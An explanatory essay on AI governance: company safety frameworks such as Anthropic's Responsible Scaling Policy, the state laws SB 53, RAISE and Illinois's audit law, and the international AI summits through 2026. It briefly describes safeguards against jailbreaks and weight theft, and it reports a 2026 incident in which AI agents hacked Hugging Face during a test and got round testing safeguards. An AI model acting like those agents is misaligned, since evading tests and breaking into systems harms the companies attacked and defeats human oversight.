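Safety frameworks began inside companies and later became a legal requirement, unlike the OECD principles, which began with governments and changed little inside companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework on 19 September 2023, and competitors then wrote their own. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. The strictest promise in the early versions was to stop work on a model the company could not make safe. That promise never became a legal duty, and Anthropic dropped it in 2026.

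### One threshold and its safeguard

A company with a safety framework lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, tests new models for them, and promises stronger protections for any model that has one. Anthropic calls these promises if-then commitments.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to give such a model at least its "ASL-3" protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and a higher number means stricter safeguards.

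Some of the ASL-3 protections stop users from getting help with a weapon. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request and answer in real time and block a narrow range of material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, and can train new classifiers on similar prompts. Anthropic aims to deny attackers long, step-by-step assistance, so it does not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

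Other protections guard the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave, which should slow any theft. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days, giving security staff time to notice.

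Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold has proved harder than building the safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having determined whether the model needed them. By February 2026 its models were passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer trial in a laboratory, and Anthropic (2026) reported that the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

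### From one company to twenty

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy its policy and lawmakers would later draw on it. This made it a norm entrepreneur with a commercial stake in the norm. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. Four more companies signed later.

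The signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain what they would do when a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

None of this was legally binding, and a company that missed the deadline risked only its reputation. Nine companies published their first framework after the summit, which suggests that the deadline and the public list of signatories had some effect. But eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, still had no framework in November 2025, nine months after the French summit.

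### What the laws require

The European Union was the first to back safety frameworks with a penalty. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the code's safety and security chapter as making the act's provisions concrete. Companies that sign this chapter must write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

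California's first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the next bill, SB 53, to that veto. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, introduced it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

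SB 53's main duties fall on frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish its framework or report an incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the bill's definition of an AI model in its analysis of an earlier draft. That definition closely follows the OECD's, so the OECD's wording has reached American state law too.

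New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the final version of March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% and replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold.

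New York departed from California's law by giving companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also describes a new office within the state's financial regulator that can issue further rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without new legislation.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
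|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | publish and follow a framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
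| New York RAISE Act | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | publish and follow a framework, report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to require large AI developers to have safety frameworks. It is also the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in those states and everywhere else.

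### Why early adopters made legislation easier

No company had published a safety framework of this kind before September 2023, so lawmakers almost certainly took the idea from industry. By 2025 they had a dozen examples to read. They could require other large developers to do what the leading ones were already doing, so they did not have to invent a safety procedure and defend it against engineers who called it unworkable.

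The industry's example was not the only cause. SB 53's official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state Senate approved the bill 37 to 0 before the final amendments. SB 53 also required much less than the bill Newsom had vetoed, so lawmakers might have agreed to it even if fewer companies had safety frameworks.

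Early adopters also supplied evidence about cost. Anthropic said that it had met its ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and that in tests its classifiers only moderately increased the computing power needed to run a model. This weakens the argument that safety rules would cripple a developer, though it is one company's account of one set of safeguards, and Anthropic expects the next levels to be far more difficult. Complying with SB 53 costs even less, because the law mostly requires documentation.

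A company that already has a framework pays little extra when the law requires one, while a competitor without one has to develop it. Early adopters therefore had a commercial reason to support legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

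The fines in California's SB 53 would hardly change a developer's behaviour on their own. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the law's main duties, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine that larger company up to $600 million. SB 53 works mostly by making restraint easier to see. Rivals can observe it, as in the two-developer game, and staff, customers and journalists can compare a company's written promises with what it did.

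### How well companies kept their promises

Two studies have tried to measure whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examined 16 companies' promises to the Biden administration on matters such as testing and security. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The researchers scored each company on its public disclosures about its conduct.

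*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, all scored at least 66%. The other ten companies scored 60% or less and averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The forum publishes technical guidance meant partly to help members keep such commitments, so membership may have improved their conduct. But the companies that cared most about safety, or had the largest policy teams, were probably the most likely to join and to sign early. The scores are based on disclosure, so they give no credit for precautions a company keeps secret.

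In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the promises in twelve companies' frameworks against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

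Low scores are to be expected when a field with a few years' experience is judged by the standards of one with decades. A more serious finding for lawmakers is that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. If a statute requires a company to follow its own framework, vague wording in the framework makes the statute hard to enforce. The gap between 18% and 54% also shows that lawmakers could require much more while asking only for measures that at least one company has already tried.

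Companies report their own lapses less often. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its policy during the policy's first year (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and had not designed tests in one domain that would show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed safety margin, saying that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably.

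### Promises that companies withdrew

Other changes to the companies' frameworks mattered more. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to stay more protective than that developer. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied it, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the many users who might share a jailbreak were a greater danger.

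Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and moved some demanding measures, such as protecting weights from theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and added a public roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

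Anthropic's commitment to pause had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

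Anthropic's main justification was that it cannot control the total risk alone. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The old policy had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

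Anthropic replaced the pause with conditional commitments. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. While Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay its models as needed to contain the risk. The standard for "highly capable" is demanding. A model would meet it, for example, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

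These promises will be hard to trigger. If Anthropic has five such competitors, and each independently has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five meet it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Anthropic also has to find out what its competitors are doing, and it judges the evidence itself. In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither promise applies, and Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause.

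Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments, but that it was better to do so openly than to break them silently later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but came to prefer the change to keeping a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to honour. They valued the risk reports for also covering models the company uses only internally. They still feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding new disclosures.

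California's SB 53, which had been in force for nearly eight weeks, did not prevent any of this, because it requires a company to follow its framework but does not require the framework to include a pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so its more ambitious promises appear to be outside the document the state can enforce. Other companies have the same incentive to promise less in any document that could expose them to a fine. The revision left the norm of publishing a framework intact but weakened the norm that a company should stop on its own, whatever its rivals do.

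### The fight over state laws

The most direct threat to the state laws is federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides them. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court victory or an act of Congress.

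Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of a national rule. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in the House of Representatives that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits nationwide, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

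A Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws.

The debate in Washington has moved some way towards the states' position. The executive order treated state laws mainly as an obstacle, whereas the July bill would make much of their content national law. MultiState (2025) had suggested that similar laws in California and New York could better withstand a federal challenge, and the July bill is consistent with that. Pre-emption could still weaken the norm, because a federal law that fixed today's requirements and barred states from adding to them would stop states from improving on one another's laws, as Illinois did on California's.

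The three state laws still stood in late October 2026, though New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's were not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. That month, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute is a free-market think tank usually wary of regulation, so its approval suggests that the norm has spread beyond the safety groups that sponsored SB 53.

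The AI industry has spent some of its money trying to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It favours a single national framework over separate state rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. Anthropic took the opposite side, saying in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

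Spending on this scale can deter legislators from sponsoring AI bills even if the committee's candidates lose, though nobody can count how many bills it has deterred. Illinois still passed its audit law with broad bipartisan support while Leading the Future was active.

### Who the rules suit

The companies had enough influence that they could be accused of writing the rules to suit themselves, and the drafting history partly supports that accusation. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and withheld risk assessments of internally used models from the public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require any. New York's bill also lost its audit requirement after months of negotiation, which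 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as heavily influenced by industry.

The revenue threshold fits less well with the charge that large companies are using regulation to protect themselves. Large companies that do this usually want rules that burden start-ups, which can least afford lawyers and compliance staff. The main duties in California and New York exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less, so they apply to the companies that helped inspire them and those companies' largest rivals.

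Technology firms were also divided over compulsory audits in Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic supported them despite other firms' objections, although audits would expose both companies to outside criticism. Self-interest may also explain their support, since a company confident of passing an audit gains when its rivals must take one.

The evidence best supports a limited version of the charge. Companies supplied the model for these laws, and lobbying in Sacramento and Albany removed many of the provisions that would have gone beyond it. The laws therefore require roughly what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic's revision showed that competition can push companies to do less. A legal requirement still has some value under that pressure, because a developer in California cannot now abandon its framework altogether without breaking the law.

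### Evaluators inside the companies

Frameworks have mostly left companies to judge their own work, and Williams and Freund see the same weakness in Anthropic's new risk reports. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They see almost the whole report and publish their criticisms. But the policy requires a review only when a model is highly capable and the public report is heavily redacted, or when the trust that helps govern Anthropic requests one.

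In October 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

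The practice may be following the same path as safety frameworks. One company adopted it, a rival did something similar within weeks, and lawmakers are already pursuing related requirements. Illinois will require yearly audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationwide. Six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law put evaluators inside frontier companies, which would again oblige rivals to do what Anthropic already does.

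An embedded evaluator could find more than an auditor. The Illinois audits will check whether a company followed its own framework, whereas someone working inside the company might notice a danger that the framework leaves out. But embedded evaluators have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Bank examiners work for a government that can restrict a bank's business or close it, while METR can only publish what it finds. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep the evaluators if their reports become embarrassing.

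A shortage of qualified people may also slow the spread of the practice. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The California committee that proposed audits in SB 53 delayed them until 2030 so that a new profession of AI auditors could grow, while Illinois has allowed only until 2028 for this. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are among the few people gaining the experience those audits will need.

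## The AI summits since 2023: a forum whose agenda changed

A series of international AI summits set the deadline that prompted several companies to publish safety frameworks. Britain started the series in November 2023, wanting governments to agree that the most advanced AI could be dangerous. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. By the Paris summit, the third in the series, the host's main interest was investment. Governments took up the danger again in autumn 2026, but mostly at other meetings.

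### Four hosts and four aims

| Summit | Host's main aim | Main text | Signatories | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | recognition that frontier AI could cause severe harm | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | none |
| Seoul, May 2024 | safety, innovation and inclusion | Seoul Declaration, ministerial statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China (ministerial statement) |
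| Paris, February 2025 | investment and wider use of AI | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | about 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | access to AI for developing countries | New Delhi Declaration | more than 80 countries, including the United States and China | no leading AI power |

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley despite objections within his party. In the declaration, governments balanced AI's "enormous global opportunities" against the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds this pairing throughout international texts on AI. The signatories promised to study the risks together and meet again. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) calls the declaration an important first step,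 but notes that its drafters did not aim for enforceable rules that could pause development.

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Leaders signed a declaration, and the next day a larger group of ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement, and apparently did not publicly explain why. Companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit.

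France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI. The statement governments signed there covers access, jobs, energy use and innovation, and deals with safety mainly by commending the earlier summits. Britain refused to sign, saying the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. The United States did not sign either, but its objection was closer to the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

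India's AI Impact Summit was the first of the series in a developing country. Its declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, such as sharing AI tools and training workers, and this time the United States signed. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, but a government with that view could still sign because the declaration required nothing of it.

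The Bletchley Declaration's 28 signatures are probably better evidence of a norm about dangerous AI than the New Delhi Declaration's roughly 80. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophe, while the New Delhi text listed voluntary projects and included no promise of restraint. The New Delhi Declaration easily passed Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point of a third of all states, or about 64 countries, but counting signatures is useful only if the text contains the norm in question.

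### What regular meetings can do for a norm

American and Chinese officials both attended the Bletchley summit, and their governments signed the same warning. The shared warning mattered because each government could later quote it to the other. But neither government learned from the summit what the other's laboratories were doing, so in the two-developer game it would have raised trust only slightly.

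A summit date also pushes governments and companies to act. Ministers dislike arriving with nothing to announce, and their officials know this months in advance. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own in the same week. The deadline works only while the next host cares whether earlier promises are kept. Some companies that had promised a framework by the Paris summit arrived without one, and France had little reason to embarrass them at an event meant to attract investment.

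The institutes have outlasted the agenda that led governments to create them. They are government bodies whose technical staff test AI models, often before release. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments agreed in Seoul to link such bodies in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

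Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of these institutes was renamed later that year and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes the turn from Bletchley to Paris as "whiplash".

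Much of the work continued under the new names. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that covers sharing information on frontier risks, coordinated tests and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The British institute still publishes unwelcome findings. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Ministers can change their language much faster than they can replace a few hundred specialists who think that testing dangerous models is their job. That belief is an early form of internalisation, though a limited one, since the institutes generally cannot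 stop a company from releasing a model.

The summits also produced a shared account of the evidence on AI. At Bletchley, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report, and some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks, and where they disagree, but does not recommend policies. Negotiators can therefore cite it without first arguing over whose scientists to believe.

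However, agreement on facts has often failed to produce agreement on what to do. The first full report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit and had little visible effect on the statement signed there. Chesterman points to climate change, on which governments struggled to act even after scientists reached a fairly clear consensus. Scientists are more divided on AI, so a report can document the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is but cannot settle it.

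### How a new host can weaken the message

The summits have no charter, permanent secretariat or fixed agenda. Each host chooses the title, the guest list and the first draft. This made the series easy to start, since nobody had to ratify anything, but it also meant that nobody was responsible for maintaining the norm when Britain handed over the chair.

Natorski's analysis suggests why the message could change without anyone openly rejecting it. Governments nearly always describe AI as both an opportunity and a risk, so a host who wants a different summit can write more about the opportunity without contradicting the previous declaration. Bletchley's signatories had welcomed AI's potential for prosperity, which let France claim continuity while organising what many attendees, according to Chesterman, saw as a trade show. This was norm erosion without the public rule-breaking that the term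 usually brings to mind. Officials who had spent a year talking about loss of control found no session in which to report progress.

Four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni warned that the organisers were playing down safety in favour of economic growth. Csernatoni also criticised AI summits as "pageantry" that produced symbolic declarations instead of enforceable rules. This criticism resembles the complaint that voluntary principles take the place of laws.

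The French also had a reasonable case for widening the agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their governments had little to gain from a discussion limited to risks in a few American, British and Chinese laboratories. Jobs, energy and access to computing power affected them directly. The wider agenda brought in about thirty more signatories than Bletchley had. India widened it further and, measured by signatures, was still more successful.

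It is also unclear how much a different host could have achieved in February 2025. President Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and had already revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI safety. Stricter wording would not have won American support, and it might have lost other signatories. Britain's refusal to sign is the best evidence that the softer wording also lost support, because Britain had founded the summit series and thought the text lacked substance. Critics suspected that Britain refused in order to align with the United States, which Downing Street denied.

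### The return of safety in autumn 2026

The UN moved more slowly than the summits. In 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, but Chesterman, who had worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, found "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. The dialogue is a yearly meeting open to every member state. The first two are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

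On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". It was responding to an incident that summer, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. That week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026) summarises the week in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tight controls on advanced AI.

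Finland and Norway led the main diplomatic initiative of the week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when an AI system crossed a capability threshold.

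No summit declaration had gone so far. News reports, including The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the Call as a demand for binding measures, but the leaders did not commit their own governments to pass a law. They did not specify who would make the testing mandatory, and their wording on an institution, "explore creating", was cautious.

The list included Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so it extended beyond rich Western countries. The United States and China were missing, as were Britain, South Korea, France and India, the four countries that had hosted the summits. Twenty countries are about a tenth of the UN's membership, well short of a tipping point.

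France returned to the subject on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting of about 50 people, many of them on video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first governments to sign. All except France had also supported the September Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

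Ten companies signed the Paris Call at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Google, Meta and China did not. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their test results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details. Developers agreed to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The parties were more tentative about serious incidents, and recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

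Several of the promises contain loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that admits no evaluators today can argue that it has nothing to change. The Paris Call also sets no deadlines, so outsiders won't be able to identify late signatories as they could identify the companies that missed the Seoul deadline. Stanciuc reports that the Call has no shared risk limits either, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

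In the French and Dutch governments' copies, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits verification, a small sign of how delicate the wording was.

On 23 November, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres tried to supply the missing deadline. He asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The deadline is weak because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor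 will have to decide whether to press governments that miss it.

Safety's return to the agenda in 2026 fits, on a small scale, Chesterman's argument that major changes to global institutions need a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the UN, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit had put safety back at the centre. The leaders who signed the September Call referred to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The Paris Call also built on the earlier meetings. It cited the Seoul commitments and gave the institutes' network a role in making test results comparable, so its drafters did not have to create a new organisation during the scare.

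### One forum for all or small groups

Some diplomats and scholars want this work to continue in a single forum open to every country. Others would let a few like-minded governments act first, an approach sometimes called minilateralism.

The usual argument for a single forum is representation. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the G7 members were the only states party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none. Governments that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to obey it or to censure those who break it. A practical argument is that if strict rules apply in only some countries, developers can move to the others.

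Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, tries to make universal membership achievable by asking very little of members. States with opposing ideologies will not agree on human rights or on how far to restrain corporations, so Bayer would leave both out. A new Global AI Treaty Organisation would work only on preventing a global catastrophe. It would monitor the development of human-level AI, set basic safety requirements and have a procedure for emergencies. Large technology companies would take part alongside governments. Once members had learned to trust one another, they could add optional agreements on other subjects.

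Bayer also looks for something the organisation could withhold, because international bodies tend to be effective when they control a bottleneck. Bayer suggests controlling the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software. Providers would sign a contract with the organisation, and member states could suspend access for those who broke it. Bayer concedes that a very capable model without such a connection could still act through people. The scheme would also do little about a company or state running a stolen model on its own machines.

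The events of 2026 make even this modest bargain look difficult. The American government objects to international governance as such, so removing the language about values would not satisfy it. Developing countries want more than protection from catastrophe. The Barbados summit was about AI safety, yet participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and its closing Call to Action urged governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in the Global South. A narrow treaty would provide neither. Many countries joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and an inclusive AI agreement may need a similar exchange.

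Small groups avoid much of this bargaining. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, draws on the history of arms control, in which expert communities sometimes worked out norms that governments later adopted more widely. Maas would accept letting "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle norms for AI, even if that made governance more fragmented. The safety institutes offer some support for this approach. Ten members were enough to begin joint testing, which would probably have started later, if at all, had it needed the consent of 193 governments. Chesterman worries that norms take time to spread beyond a small group, and that there may not be enough time for this with AI.

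*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and advises against waiting for summits at all, since the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries are already writing incompatible rules. This advice is sensible for a bank or hospital deciding how to use AI, which is the article's main subject. It is less reassuring when a model could escape human control, because one country with lax rules could endanger all the others.

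The Paris Call suggests that a small group of governments can have some influence on companies whose own governments stay away. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it even though the United States did not. But it demanded little, and Google and Meta ignored it without obvious consequences. A group with a large market could apply more pressure by making access conditional on safety, as the EU already does to some extent through the AI Act. Aguirre urges every country to license advanced AI and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. None of the governments that signed the Paris Call threatened anything like this.

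China may also see a Western-led club that forms without it as a rival to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. If the club looks like an opposing bloc, each new member could make China less willing to join, whereas in the threshold model each new member makes the remaining countries more willing.

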